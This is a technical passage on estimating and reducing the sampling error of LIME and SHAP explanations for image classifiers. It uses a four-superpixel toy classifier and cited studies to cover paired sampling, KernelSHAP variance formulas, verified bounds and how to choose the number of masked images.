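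Revealing the d superpixels one by one gives a contribution for each and requires d − 1 new masked images, since every order starts with the fully hidden image and ends with the original. In the toy example, 100 masked images are enough for 33 orders, which give a standard error of 0.049 for A. The Sampling explainer in SHAP has a default budget of 2d + 2,048 classifier runs, which would cover about 36 complete orders for 60 superpixels.

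The textbook formula can fail badly when m is small and a superpixel matters only in certain combinations. With five orders, there is a 13 per cent chance that A never comes last of the three. The program would then report a coefficient of 0.20 with a standard error of zero.

Following each order with its reverse is a simple way to improve the estimate. If A comes last in one order, it comes first in the other, and its two contributions average 0.50. If A comes between B and C, it is also in the middle of the reversed order, and the average is 0.20. The average of a pair has a variance of 0.02, compared with 0.04 for the average of two independent orders, so pairing halves the variance for the same number of orders. The two contributions in a pair are not independent, so the standard error must be calculated with each pair's average as one observation.

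Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved in *Shapley Values* that averaging each superpixel's contributions in one order and its reverse gives its exact SHAP value if the classifier has no interactions among three or more superpixels. If the toy classifier's interaction involved only A and B, A would contribute 0.20 in one order and 0.80 in the other, and the average, 0.50, would be its exact SHAP value. With 60 superpixels, this would take only 118 masked images plus the original and the fully hidden one. An image classifier is likely to have some larger interactions, but the less it depends on them, the more it helps to pair each order with its reverse.

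### The two versions of KernelSHAP

Covert and Lee found KernelSHAP's error hard to analyse because its regression combines two random quantities: how often each pair of superpixels appears together in the sampled masks, and what the classifier returns for those masks. The probability of every mask is known, so the first quantity can be replaced with the exact expected frequency. Covert and Lee used this to construct a second version of KernelSHAP, which they proved to be unbiased.

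All superpixels have the same chance of being visible, so the unbiased version simplifies to a plain average. For each mask, take

[v(full) − v(hidden)] / d + k (zᵢ − s/d) v(z)

where v(z) is the output for the mask, s is the number of visible superpixels, zᵢ is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 otherwise, and k = 1/(½ − p), with p the probability that a given pair of superpixels are both visible. The mean of these n numbers is the estimated SHAP value, and their standard deviation divided by √n is its standard error. By the central limit theorem, the estimates approach a normal distribution centred on the true SHAP values as n grows. Covert and Lee write its covariance matrix as

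C Cov(z v(z)) Cᵀ / n, where C = A⁻¹ − A⁻¹11ᵀA⁻¹ / (1ᵀA⁻¹1)

Here A is the expected value of zzᵀ and **1** is a column of ones.

For four superpixels, p is 5/22 and k is 11/3. With 100 masks, the standard error is 0.047 for A and 0.086 for D. D's standard error is so large because a single mask can change its average a lot. For example, a mask that shows A, B and C without D has an output of 1.00 and enters D's average as 0.225 − 2.75, or about −2.5. Other masks balance this out only when many are sampled.

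The original version avoids much of this variation because its regression reproduces the linear part of the classifier, and only the part it can't fit causes errors. If the classifier were exactly linear, the original version would have no error, as with LIME, while the unbiased version would still vary from run to run. In Covert and Lee's tests on four tabular datasets, the unbiased version needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many masks to reach the same accuracy. They also ran both versions 250 times on one prediction from census data and found the original's bias negligible, so they recommend the original even though its theory is more difficult.

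Mayer and Wüthrich supplied the missing theory in 2025. They proved that the original version's estimates also approach a normal distribution, with a covariance matrix that has the same sandwich form as the robust formula for LIME. For a single superpixel, it reduces to

variance = k² × mean[ δ(z)² (zᵢ − s/d)² ] / n

where δ(z) is the misfit and the mean runs over masks drawn with KernelSHAP's probabilities. To apply the formula to a real photograph, one replaces the misfit with the residuals from the fitted surrogate and averages over the sampled masks. The user also has to switch off the default selection of ten features, which the formula does not allow for.

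The toy classifier's misfit under SHAP is 0 when none of A, B and C is visible, −0.20 when one is, −0.40 when two are and 0 when all three are. The formula gives a standard error of 0.51/√n for A and 0.37/√n for D. Ordinary regression software calculates standard errors as if the misfit were equally large everywhere, and would give 0.47/√n for both. That would make A's interval 7 per cent too narrow and D's 28 per cent too wide. BayesSHAP's credible intervals depend on a similar assumption about the misfit.

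Mayer and Wüthrich tested their formula on an invented function of four features, repeating the estimate 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes. The standard deviations predicted by the formula closely matched the observed ones, even at the smallest sample size of 256 masks. That is many masks for four features, so the result does not guarantee similar accuracy with 256 masks and 60 superpixels.

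### Pairing each mask with its complement

Covert and Lee also proposed pairing for KernelSHAP. For each mask it draws, the program also uses the complement, which shows what the mask hides and hides what it shows. The misfits of the two enter the regression with opposite signs, so they cancel if they are equal. In the toy example, a mask that shows one of A, B and C has a misfit of −0.20 and its complement has a misfit of −0.40, so half of the larger misfit cancels. For the same number of masks, pairing reduces the variance to a fifth.

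The table compares the toy classifier's standard errors for about 100 masks, using the large-sample formulas.

| Method | A | D |
|---|---|---|
| Random orders | 0.049 | 0 |
| Orders paired with their reverses | 0.035 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP, unbiased | 0.047 | 0.086 |
| KernelSHAP, original | 0.051 | 0.037 |
| KernelSHAP, original, with paired masks | 0.023 | 0.017 |

Pairing does not always save computation. If a mask and its complement had misfits of the same size but opposite sign, the errors would reinforce each other, and the second mask would add no information. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that pairing never increases the variance, but they compared n pairs with n single masks, so the paired version used twice as many classifier runs. Interactions between two superpixels always produce equal misfits on a mask and its complement, so pairing removes the error they cause. Covert and Lee tested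 pairing on four tabular datasets, but not on images, and found that KernelSHAP needed 2.5 to 14 times as many masks without it.

Paired KernelSHAP gives the smallest standard error for A, but its estimate for D may not be exactly zero. With random orders, interactions among one group of superpixels never affect the estimates for superpixels that do not interact with that group. Mayer and Wüthrich showed this difference with a five-feature function whose first two features did not interact with the other three. One order and its reverse gave the first feature's exact value, −0.815, while KernelSHAP with 100 pairs of masks gave −0.859. In another example, with ten features, KernelSHAP was more precise than random orders for the same number of function evaluations. Random orders may still be better for someone who mainly wants to identify regions with no effect.

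### Estimating the error and deciding when to stop

No one had a variance formula for the original KernelSHAP when Covert and Lee wrote their paper, so they suggested dividing the n masks into groups of m, fitting a surrogate to each group and calculating the covariance of the results. Since the variance appeared to shrink in proportion to 1/n, multiplying this covariance by m/n would give the covariance for all n masks.

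Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, could not reliably estimate variances by dividing the masks into groups. With 20 groups, the estimates were occasionally wildly wrong. More groups might have helped, but each would have had fewer masks, and a group with too few masks cannot determine its coefficients. They found the bootstrap usable, which resamples the masks already processed instead of dividing them.

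In their main experiments, Goldwasser and Hooker chose a third method, which is unsuitable for many image explanations. It measures how much the output for each mask varies with the background data drawn to fill in the hidden features, and calculates how this variation affects the coefficients. They argue that the choice of masks adds little variation because KernelSHAP has little bias, but an estimator with little bias can still vary widely from one set of masks to the next. If the software replaces each hidden superpixel with its mean colour, the output for a given mask never varies, so the method gives a standard error of zero, when the correct figure for A with 100 unpaired masks is 0.051. In their tabular data, the background draws probably caused most of the variation, which would explain why this method and the bootstrap gave similar results.

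Once a program has standard errors, it can decide for itself when to stop. Covert and Lee propose stopping when the largest standard error falls below a fraction t of the gap between the largest and smallest coefficients, with t = 0.01 as an example. The gap in the toy example is 0.40, so the largest standard error would have to fall to 0.004. The program can also forecast how many masks this will take:

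masks needed = n × [ largest standard error / (t × gap) ]²

The forecast is about 16,200 with 100 unpaired masks and about 3,250 with paired masks. Four superpixels would not require either number, but the calculation is the same for 60. In Covert and Lee's tests, forecasts tended to be too high early in the run and improved as it continued.

The rule requires more masks when the gap between coefficients is small, so a photograph in which no region stands out needs many, even if its coefficients are already precise enough for the user's purpose. The R package shapr uses a similar procedure by default when there are more than five features. It estimates the variances with the bootstrap and adds masks until the variances fall below a threshold.

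### Control variates

Goldwasser and Hooker's own proposal, ControlSHAP, reduces the error by using a second, simpler model whose exact SHAP values are known. The program estimates SHAP values for both models from the same random masks or orders. If the estimate for the simple model comes out too high, the estimate for the classifier is probably too high as well, so the program corrects it:

corrected estimate = estimate − α × (estimate for simple model − its exact value)

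The best choice of α reduces the variance by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two estimates. The simple model is a Taylor approximation of the classifier around the original input. It uses the classifier's slopes at that input and, in one version, its curvature.

For the toy classifier, a second-order Taylor approximation around the full photograph replaces ABC with AB + AC + BC − A − B − C + 1. The approximation is correct for every mask except those that hide all three. In it, A contributes −0.40 if it appears first of the three, 0.20 if it appears second and 0.80 if it appears last, so A's exact SHAP value in the approximation is 0.20. With α = 0.5, A's corrected contributions to the real classifier are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.50, in the same order. The variance per order falls from 0.08 to 0.02 without additional masks.

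Goldwasser and Hooker tested the method on five tabular datasets, calculating each set of SHAP values 50 times with 1,000 masks. For neural networks with KernelSHAP, the typical variance of the top five features fell by 40 to 92 per cent when they modelled the correlations between features. When they treated the features as independent, the change ranged from a 1 per cent increase to an 86 per cent reduction. They suggest that the independent version does worse because neural networks are less smooth. Image classifiers may benefit less, since a Taylor approximation at the original photograph could be inaccurate for images with half their superpixels hidden. Users can estimate the correlation ρ from the same run to check how much the correction has helped.

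### SHAP programs for images

The Partition explainer uses fixed nested blocks and draws no random masks, so a second run with the same settings and the same replacement for hidden pixels gives the same coefficients. Its standard error over repeated runs is therefore zero, but the coefficients can still be wrong if the explainer reaches its limit on model evaluations before it has divided the blocks finely enough.

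Suppose the program first divides the toy photograph into two equal blocks, AB and CD. AB raises the output by 0.30 if it appears first and by 0.90 if it appears second, so its value is the average, 0.60. The value of CD is 0.30. If the budget runs out at this point, the program spreads each value evenly over its block, and D receives 0.15 although it has no effect on the classifier's output. If the program continues to the individual superpixels, A, B, C and D receive 0.35, 0.25, 0.30 and 0. These differ from the ordinary SHAP values because the program never uses an order that breaks up a block, such as A, C, B, D. Increasing the budget and checking whether the coefficients change is more informative in this case than repeating the run.

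The Deep explainer compares the photograph with a background image rather than hiding superpixels. It passes the difference in output back through the network, layer by layer, using approximate rules. According to *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019), an earlier formulation used the average input as its only reference, while the revised method uses a distribution of background images. The randomness comes from the choice of these images. The approximate rules introduce a separate error that more background images will not remove.

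The Gradient explainer uses the network's gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. The formula in innsight's *Expected Gradients*, a page in the documentation of an R package for interpreting neural networks, is

E[ (x − x′) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x ]

where x is the photograph, x′ is a random background image and α is a random number between 0 and 1. Each draw blends the two images in random proportions, takes the gradient there and multiplies it by the difference between the images. Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch, can also add random noise to the photograph.

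The estimate is again an average of independent draws, so its standard error is the standard deviation of the draws divided by the square root of the number of draws. Suppose the toy classifier's formula also holds for partly faded superpixels, and the background is the fully hidden image. At blend α, the gradient for A is 0.20 + 0.60α². Its mean is 0.40, the same as the SHAP value, and its standard deviation is 0.18. SHAP takes 200 draws by default, which gives a standard error of 0.013. Captum takes five by default, which gives 0.080. A real network may respond quite differently to faded images than to masked ones, so the Gradient explainer and KernelSHAP can converge to different values.

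SHAP's Gradient explainer can return variances, but users should check whether these are variances of single draws or of the average before calculating an interval. The variances are also for individual pixels. Errors in neighbouring pixels are usually correlated, so for a superpixel one has to add up the pixel values within each draw and then calculate the standard deviation of the sums.

### The error from using few background images

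When KernelSHAP takes its replacements from background images, the SHAP value is the average of the values each background image would give on its own. If the program draws N background images at random, the standard error due to that sampling is the standard deviation of those separate values divided by √N.

Suppose that in a quarter of the background images, the patch at C's position looks enough like a dog's muzzle for the classifier to treat C as visible even when it is hidden. With those images, the SHAP value is 0 for C and 0.50 for A. With the others, it is 0.20 for C and 0.40 for A. The averages over all the background images are 0.15 for C and 0.425 for A. With ten randomly chosen background images, C's standard error is 0.027, even if the program runs all sixteen masks with each image. With 100 images, it is 0.009.

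An interval based only on the masks leaves out the error from the choice of background images. The total variance is the average mask-sampling variance plus the variance due to that choice, and drawing more masks reduces only the first part. According to the documentation for SHAP's Deep explainer, 100 background images give a good estimate and 1,000 give a very good one. With N background images, the standard error shrinks as 1/√N and the variance as 1/N, though the documentation gives 1/√N for the variance. Computing time increases in proportion to N.

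*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that larger background sets gave more stable SHAP values and rankings, and recommended using as many images or records as practical. It covered only one dataset and one network, so it does not establish a general minimum. *Low resource entanglement classification from neural network interpretability* (2026), which applies the Deep explainer to a problem in quantum physics, uses repeated random samples to reduce the error from small datasets. Averaging ten runs, each with a separate random set of 100 background images, is about as precise as one run with 1,000, and the spread of the ten results also provides a standard error.

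*Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) provides some direct evidence from images. It uses half of each batch of 32 images as the background for the other half, and calculates a SHAP-based measure of how much a classifier relies on position. Over six runs with the same trained network, the measure had a mean of 0.3854 and a standard deviation of 0.0039, about 1 per cent of the mean. Larger batches hardly changed this. But the measure summarises many images, so errors in single explanations can cancel out. The coefficients for one photograph with 16 background images could be much less stable.

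Background error is harder to separate from mask-sampling error in practice than in theory. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compared explanations of tabular predictions across five random draws of 100 background records. It warns against attributing all the disagreement to the background, because the seed meant to control KernelSHAP's masks had no effect when the program used only a sample of them. Saving the masks and reusing them with each background set makes it possible to measure background error alone.

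### Guaranteed bounds

A confidence interval can miss the SHAP value it estimates because of an unlucky sample. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this risk with VeriSHAP, an algorithm that calculates lower and upper limits that are mathematically guaranteed to contain the SHAP value. The limits therefore have no confidence level, and given enough time they meet at the exact value.

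VeriSHAP uses branch and bound, a general technique for ruling out large numbers of possibilities at once. For A in the toy example, it starts with all eight sets of B, C and D that could already be visible when A appears. A contributes between 0.20 and 0.80 to each set, so its SHAP value must also lie in that range. The algorithm then divides the sets into those without B and those with B, each group having a total weight of ½. Without B, A's contribution is always 0.20, so that group doesn't need to be divided again. With B, the contribution is still between 0.20 and 0.80, which narrows the range for the SHAP value to between 0.20 and 0.50.

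The algorithm then divides the second group by whether C is visible, after which A's contribution is constant within each group. A contributes 0.20 when B is visible but C is not (weight 1/6), and 0.80 when both are visible (weight 1/3). The SHAP value is therefore ½ × 0.20 + 1/6 × 0.20 + 1/3 × 0.80 = 0.40. The algorithm never has to consider whether D is visible, and each irrelevant superpixel it can ignore this way halves the number of cases.

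VeriSHAP can find limits for a whole group of masks without running each one. It lets each undecided entry of the mask take any value between 0 and 1 and calculates the range of possible results in each layer. For example, if B and C are undecided and a neuron calculates 3B − 2C, its result lies between −2 and 3. If the next step replaces negative numbers with zero, the range becomes 0 to 3. After many layers, these ranges can become much wider than the range of outputs that actually occur. VeriSHAP's standard setting combines them with linear limits, which are tighter, and dividing the groups narrows the limits further. For a linear model, the first limits are already exact.

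Boetius and colleagues applied the algorithm to a small convolutional network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They divided an image of a 2 into an 8 by 8 grid, which allows 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) masks, and explained the network's score for the digit 4. The limits were close enough to show a pattern after 25 seconds, and VeriSHAP had the exact SHAP values of all 64 squares after 34 seconds. This was possible because the network's output was constant over large groups of masks. One likely reason is that the experiment hid squares by making them black, and much of an MNIST image is already black, so hiding many of the squares changes little or nothing.

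The number of features does not reliably predict how long VeriSHAP will take. Boetius and colleagues tested it on tabular data with 100 background records and a limit of ten minutes. It found exact values for up to 25 features, with a median time of 316 seconds in the largest case. For a sonar dataset with 60 features, it took 13 seconds to narrow the limits to their midpoint plus or minus 10 per cent of the network's output, but it ran out of time or memory before reaching 1 per cent. It failed to find tight limits for three other datasets with 28, 56 and 58 features. The width of the first limits predicted fairly well how much more computation was needed, so a user can often tell early when the algorithm will not find tight limits.

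Computation time also depends on the type of network. On a mushroom dataset, computing exact values took 25 seconds for a piecewise-linear network and 670 seconds for one that used tanh. Even the networks that Boetius and colleagues tested on colour images were small by current standards, with two convolutional layers each, and they raised the time limit to two hours for these networks.

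## How many masked images are needed?

For a fixed image, segmentation, replacement and classifier, raising the number of masked images, n, reduces mask-sampling error without changing the target values. By default, LIME uses 1,000 masks for every photograph, and KernelSHAP uses 2d + 2,048, which depends only on the number of superpixels, d. But some photographs need many times more masks than others for the same precision.

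The standard errors in the previous sections all have the form c/√n, where c depends on the method and the classifier. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many masks, and one more reliable decimal place takes a hundred times as many. For a 95 per cent confidence interval that extends h to either side of the estimate,

masks needed = (1.96 × c / h)²

For A in the toy classifier, c is 0.30 for LIME with equal weights, 0.38 for LIME with a bandwidth of 0.25, 0.51 for the original KernelSHAP, and 0.23 for KernelSHAP with paired masks. The table shows roughly how many masks each method needs.

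| Half-width h | LIME, equal weights | LIME, bandwidth 0.25 | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 138 | 220 | 400 | 80 |
| 0.02 | 864 | 1,380 | 2,490 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 3,457 | 5,530 | 9,980 | 2,000 |

The toy photograph has only sixteen masks, so in practice one would run them all. With ten superpixels there are 1,024 masks, and running them all still takes about as much computation as LIME's default run. The formula is meant for photographs with too many superpixels to run every mask.

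For LIME with equal weights, c is twice the standard deviation of the misfit. LIME's software returns R², so a user can estimate it without any matrix algebra:

c ≈ 2 × (standard deviation of the outputs) × √(1 − R²)

In the toy example, the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.27 and R² is 0.70, so c is again 0.30. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most 0.5 and c is at most 1. About 9,600 masks are therefore enough to bring the half-width down to 0.02 for any classifier. With the default 1,000 masks, the half-width is at most about 0.06. Whether that is good enough depends on the size of the coefficients. If the coefficients of 60 superpixels add up to 0.90, their average is 0.015, and an error of 0.06 would be much larger than most of them.

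The square-root law is a large-sample result. With barely more masks than superpixels, the regression is close to having no unique solution, and errors grow much faster than the law predicts.

### Forecasting n from a short run

Slack and colleagues use the law to forecast what they call "perturbations-to-go", the number of further masks a user needs after a short first run. Their derivation starts from BayesLIME's variance for a coefficient, which is s² (the average weighted squared residual) times a diagonal entry of V. To find that entry, they replace the matrix inside V by its expected value. Each superpixel is visible in half of all masks and each pair in a quarter. With n masks of average weight w̄, the matrix therefore has nw̄/2 on its diagonal and nw̄/4 everywhere else, if one ignores the small contribution of the penalty. Inverting it gives diagonal entries of about 4/(nw̄), so the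 coefficient's variance is about 4s²/(nw̄). Setting 1.96 standard deviations equal to h, solving for n and subtracting the S masks already used gives

further masks = 4s² × 1.96² / (w̄h²) − S

For the toy classifier with equal weights, s² is 0.0225 and w̄ is 1. A half-width of 0.02 requires 864 masks in total, or 764 more after a first run of 100. Slack and colleagues call h the width of the interval, but their formula treats it as the half-width. An interval with a full width of 0.02 therefore requires h = 0.01, which takes 3,457 masks.

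The forecast's accuracy depends on the first run's estimate of s². With 100 masks, both the estimate and the forecast have a standard error of about 12 per cent for the toy classifier. Unequal weights cause a more systematic error, because the formula assumes that a mask's weight is unrelated to which superpixels it shows. With a bandwidth of 0.25, s² is 0.0126 and w̄ is 0.50, so the formula gives about 960 masks. Based on the robust standard error, about 1,380 are actually needed, and 960 would leave a half-width of 0.024. The discrepancy should be small for a photograph with 60 superpixels.

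Slack and colleagues tested the forecast on 100 MNIST images of the digit 4, with first runs of 200 masks and six levels of precision. At the loosest level, the forecasts ranged from 200 to 5,000 masks depending on the image. At stricter levels they went up to 20,000, while some images still needed no more than the original 200, so no single default could suit every image. Since n is proportional to the variance of the misfit, the 25-fold range at the loosest level implies that the misfit's standard deviation differed at least fivefold between images, even though the digit and the network were the same.

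When Slack and colleagues then ran the recommended number of masks, the intervals were close to the requested size. They found the same for ImageNet photographs of French bulldogs, although they tried a narrower range of precisions because the number of masks became very high. This shows that 200 masks were enough to estimate the size of the misfit. It does not separately test coverage, because the same model produced both the forecast and the final intervals.

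### Choosing masks instead of drawing them blindly

Slack and colleagues also tried to make each classifier run more informative. Their method, focused sampling, generates a pool of candidate masks and calculates how uncertain the current surrogate is about the output for each one:

predictive variance = (zᵀVz + 1) × s² × n/(n − 2)

It then picks a batch of masks at random, giving those with higher variance a higher probability, runs the classifier on the batch and refits the surrogate. A temperature setting controls how strongly the probability depends on the variance. For a given fit, s² is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on zᵀVz, which is large for combinations of superpixels that the earlier masks covered poorly.

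A comparison of focused and random sampling used 100 French bulldog photographs and batches of 50. The reference was an explanation from 10,000 random masks. Focused sampling came within 0.1 of the reference, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between coefficients, after 300 classifier runs, while random sampling took more than 450.

A saving of about a third is useful if the classifier is slow, but it carries a risk of bias. LIME's target values depend on how often each mask occurs, because the surrogate cannot fit all of the masks. If a program samples certain masks more often and doesn't correct for this in the regression, the coefficients can converge to different values. Slack and colleagues checked for this bias and found little sign of it. After about 1,000 runs, the distance from the reference was around 0.06. This is reassuring for the photographs and network they tested,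 but it does not rule out a larger shift for a classifier that the surrogate fits less well.

### What the theorems guarantee

A forecast relies on an estimated misfit. A worst-case theorem avoids this by giving a number of masks that is sufficient for every classifier. Garreau and Mardaoui proved one for LIME without the ridge penalty. If the classifier's output never exceeds 1 in size, the whole list of coefficients will be within a distance ε of its target, except with probability η, once n reaches the order of

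ε⁻² × d⁷ × exp(4 / bandwidth²) × log(8d/η)

At the default bandwidth of 0.25, the exponential alone is e⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10²⁷. With 60 superpixels, ε = 0.02 and η = 0.05, the product is about 4 × 10⁴⁴, excluding the numerical constants that the short form of the theorem omits. A photograph with 60 superpixels has only about 10¹⁸ different masks.

The theorem is correct but useless for setting n. It proves that LIME's coefficients converge for any bounded classifier, which should not be taken for granted, and its factor ε⁻² is the square-root law again. The other factors arise because the proof has to cover the least favourable case. For example, e⁶⁴ is the eighth power of e⁸, the reciprocal of a fully hidden image's weight, but images this heavily masked hardly ever occur and the typical weight is about 0.50. Garreau and Mardaoui describe the control as "quite poor" when d is large or the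 bandwidth small. In their experiments, they used 1,000 masks to explain simple detectors that respond when certain pixels of a handwritten digit are bright, and five repeated runs agreed well with the theoretical values. When two superpixels contain the detector's pixels, the misfit is always ±0.25, so 1,000 masks should give a standard error of only 0.016.

Tan and colleagues proved a still looser bound for their version of LIME, with d⁹ × 2⁸ᵈ × exp(8/bandwidth²) in place of the middle factors. They also proposed GLIME-Binomial, which draws masks in proportion to their weights and then counts them equally, and proved a much smaller bound for it. They conclude from the two bounds that LIME needs exponentially more masks. This does not follow, because both bounds are upper limits and LIME may need far fewer masks than its bound. Experiments are needed to show whether GLIME-Binomial requires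 fewer masks than LIME.

Much tighter guarantees exist for SHAP. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) changes how KernelSHAP selects its masks. A leverage score measures how much a single row of data can influence a regression. The paper shows that in the SHAP regression, a mask with s of the d superpixels visible has a leverage score of 1/C(d, s), so the masks of each size have the same total leverage. Its method, Leverage SHAP, therefore chooses the number of visible superpixels uniformly between 1 and d − 1, then picks which ones to show. KernelSHAP draws nearly empty and nearly complete masks more often than Leverage SHAP does.

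For a failure probability δ, they proved that a number of masks of the order of

d log(d/δ) + d/(εδ)

is enough to bring the surrogate's weighted squared misfit within a factor of 1 + ε of the smallest possible. The total squared error of the SHAP values is then at most εγ times the sum of their squares, where γ compares the part of the output that the surrogate misses with the part that it captures. For the toy classifier, γ is 3.4 and the total squared error is at most about ε. An overall error of 0.02 with 95 per cent probability requires ε = 0.0004, and the second term is then about 200,000. The variance formulas suggest that roughly 1,200 masks would do with paired KernelSHAP. The guarantee is still pessimistic, but by a factor in the hundreds. Garreau and Mardaoui's bound for the same photograph exceeds 10³⁶.

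Musco and Witter compared the methods on eight tabular datasets, using tree-based models whose exact SHAP values are quick to compute. Leverage SHAP's squared error was about half that of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP, which already pairs masks and avoids repeats. Squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of masks, so KernelSHAP would need about twice as many masks to match Leverage SHAP. On the dataset with the largest errors, with ten masks per feature, Leverage SHAP's mean squared error was 1.4 per cent of the summed squares of the true values. The library version's was 2.3 per cent, and that of a basic KernelSHAP that neither pairs masks nor avoids repeats was 11.8 per cent. Musco and Witter did not test any image classifiers. They report that Tyler Chen and colleagues have since proved guarantees for KernelSHAP itself that hold for a finite number of masks.

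*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the theory most relevant to forecasting. It shows that many estimators of Shapley and Banzhaf values have the same leading error term. Each behaves like a method that calculates the exact values for a simple stand-in model and uses the random masks only to correct for the difference between that model and the classifier. The mean squared error is then approximately a variance divided by n, and the variance depends on how the masks are drawn and how well the stand-in fits. For instance, the unbiased KernelSHAP has large errors because its stand-in is zero everywhere.

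Liu and colleagues also proved that the approximation becomes accurate once n is of the order of d multiplied by some power of log d. The square-root law can therefore hold before n approaches the number of possible masks, which supports forecasting from a first run of moderate size. The result does not give an exact threshold. For 60 superpixels, d log d is about 250 and d(log d)² is about 1,000, so the default settings may be close to the point where the law becomes reliable.

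Their estimator, EASE, also begins with a first run, which it uses to fit a stand-in model and estimate which masks are likely to have large residuals. It then samples those masks more often and corrects for the uneven sampling. In their experiments, EASE had a lower mean squared error than existing estimators for the same number of evaluations.

### What happens on photographs

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) ran the most extensive test of random seeds on photographs in *SAM*. They took 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all their networks classified correctly, divided each into 50 superpixels and ran LIME with five seeds. They compared the heatmaps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The average was 0.56 for ResNet-50 and 0.59 for GoogLeNet. Heatmaps made with 500 masks also differed noticeably from those made with 1,000.

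An SSIM of 0.56 cannot be converted directly into a standard error. The index compares local patterns across the whole heatmap, so small random differences among dozens of unimportant superpixels can lower it considerably. Bansal and colleagues also measured how much the seed affected the usefulness of each explanation. In one test, they started from a blank image, restored the pixels with the highest coefficients first, and recorded how quickly the class probability rose. ResNet-50's average score was 0.72 and typically varied by only 0.04 between seeds, which suggests that LIME usually found the important regions. When they used the heatmaps to locate the main object, however, the error rate averaged 0.30 and varied by 0.16, so the same number of masks can be adequate for one purpose and not for another.

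Average scores over the whole dataset hardly depended on the seed, because errors in individual explanations cancel out. An average over 1,735 photographs therefore needs far fewer masks per photograph than an explanation of a single photograph.

The instability that Tan and colleagues found is harder to interpret. In one example, two LIME runs with 16,384 masks each had a Jaccard index below 0.4. Across their photographs, R² was close to zero at bandwidths of 0.25 and 0.5, so the surrogate predicted nearly the same output for every mask. Both results fit their diagnosis that the ridge penalty had outweighed the data, but the experiments used L2 distance instead of LIME's default cosine distance. Anyone who uses L2 with a small bandwidth should remove the penalty or widen the bandwidth before adding more masks.

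GLIME-Binomial's rankings agree far more closely at a bandwidth of 0.25, with a Jaccard index for the top 20 superpixels of 0.95 after 128 masks and 0.998 after 1,024. At that bandwidth, the formula in the paper gives each superpixel a probability of about one in nine million of being hidden. For a photograph with 60 superpixels, more than 99 per cent of runs with 1,024 masks would contain only copies of the original. If the experiment followed that formula, the rankings agreed because the masked images contained almost no information about which superpixels mattered.

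The results at a bandwidth of 5 are more informative. At this bandwidth, GLIME-Binomial keeps each superpixel with probability 0.51 and weights all masks equally, which is practically the same as LIME with equal weights. The table gives the average agreement between runs with ten different seeds.

| Masks | Jaccard index, top 20 | Shared superpixels |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.49 | 13 |
| 256 | 0.55 | 14 |
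| 512 | 0.61 | 15 |
| 1,024 | 0.66 | 16 |

Using eight times as many masks should reduce the standard errors by almost two thirds, yet the two lists share only three more superpixels. Many coefficients ranked near twentieth are probably so similar that even small errors change their order. For comparison, two random selections of 20 superpixels out of 60 would share about seven.

### Stopping when the order is settled

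Sometimes the order of the superpixels is all a user needs. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, developed a version of LIME that increases n until the order is unlikely to change in a new run. It selects features with the lasso, which adds them to the surrogate one at a time, each time choosing the feature most strongly correlated with the current residuals. Before accepting the leading candidate, S-LIME tests whether its lead over the runner-up is large enough to survive another random sample. It accepts if

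c₁ − c₂ > z × √(2v/n)

where c₁ and c₂ are the two correlations, v is the estimated variance of the difference for a single mask, and z is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The 2 is there because the current run and the imagined repeat both contain sampling error. If the test fails, S-LIME replaces n with

n × (required z / observed z)²

and starts again with the larger sample.

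In the toy classifier, A has a correlation of 0.175 with the output (after rescaling each superpixel's entries to −1 and +1) and B has 0.125. The variance v is 0.01375. A run of 20 masks that matched these values exactly would have an observed z of 1.35, so S-LIME would require 20 × (1.645/1.35)², or about 30 masks. Ranking A and B therefore takes far fewer masks than estimating A to within 0.02, which takes 864. If A and B had equal target values, though, no number of masks would be enough to rank one above the other. Zhou and colleagues therefore set a maximum, after which the program finishes without further tests.

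"S-LIME: Stabilized-LIME for Model Explanation" compares 20 runs each of LIME and S-LIME explaining a random forest's prediction from breast cancer data. LIME runs often disagreed about the most important feature, with an average Jaccard index of 0.61, while S-LIME always chose the same one. For the five most important features, the index was 0.59 for LIME and 0.85 for S-LIME, which could use up to 10,000 samples. For a recurrent neural network with 600 inputs, the index was between 0.17 and 0.37 for LIME and between 0.78 and 1 for S-LIME, with the maximum raised to 100,000 samples. None of the experiments used images. S-LIME compares only the top two candidates at each step, so its 5 per cent significance level does not apply to the whole list of selected features.

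### A procedure for choosing n

The following steps work for LIME and KernelSHAP when each hidden superpixel has a fixed replacement. If the photograph has ten or fewer superpixels, running every possible mask once is simpler.

1. Choose the half-width h before looking at any results. To report the size of a coefficient, a tenth of the largest one you expect is a reasonable start. To decide which of two superpixels matters more, choose an h smaller than the smallest difference you would care about, and apply the remaining steps to the difference between their coefficients.

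2. Fix the segmentation, replacement and bandwidth, and do a first run with at least ten masks per superpixel. Save the masks, weights and outputs. For 60 superpixels this means 600 masks, enough to keep the small-sample correction to the standard error at around 5 per cent.

3. Calculate robust standard errors for the superpixels of interest and take the largest. With paired masks, treat each pair as one observation.

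4. Forecast the total as n × (1.96 × standard error / h)². For the toy classifier, a first run of 100 masks with a standard error of 0.030 gives 100 × (0.0588/0.02)², or 864.

5. If the forecast exceeds your budget, spend the budget and report the wider interval. Otherwise, draw the remaining masks with a new random seed, combine them with the first set and refit the surrogate to all of them.

6. Calculate the standard errors again. If the interval is still too wide, repeat the forecast once and add the missing masks. Avoid checking after every small batch and stopping at the first favourable result, because this makes errors more likely than the stated confidence level suggests.

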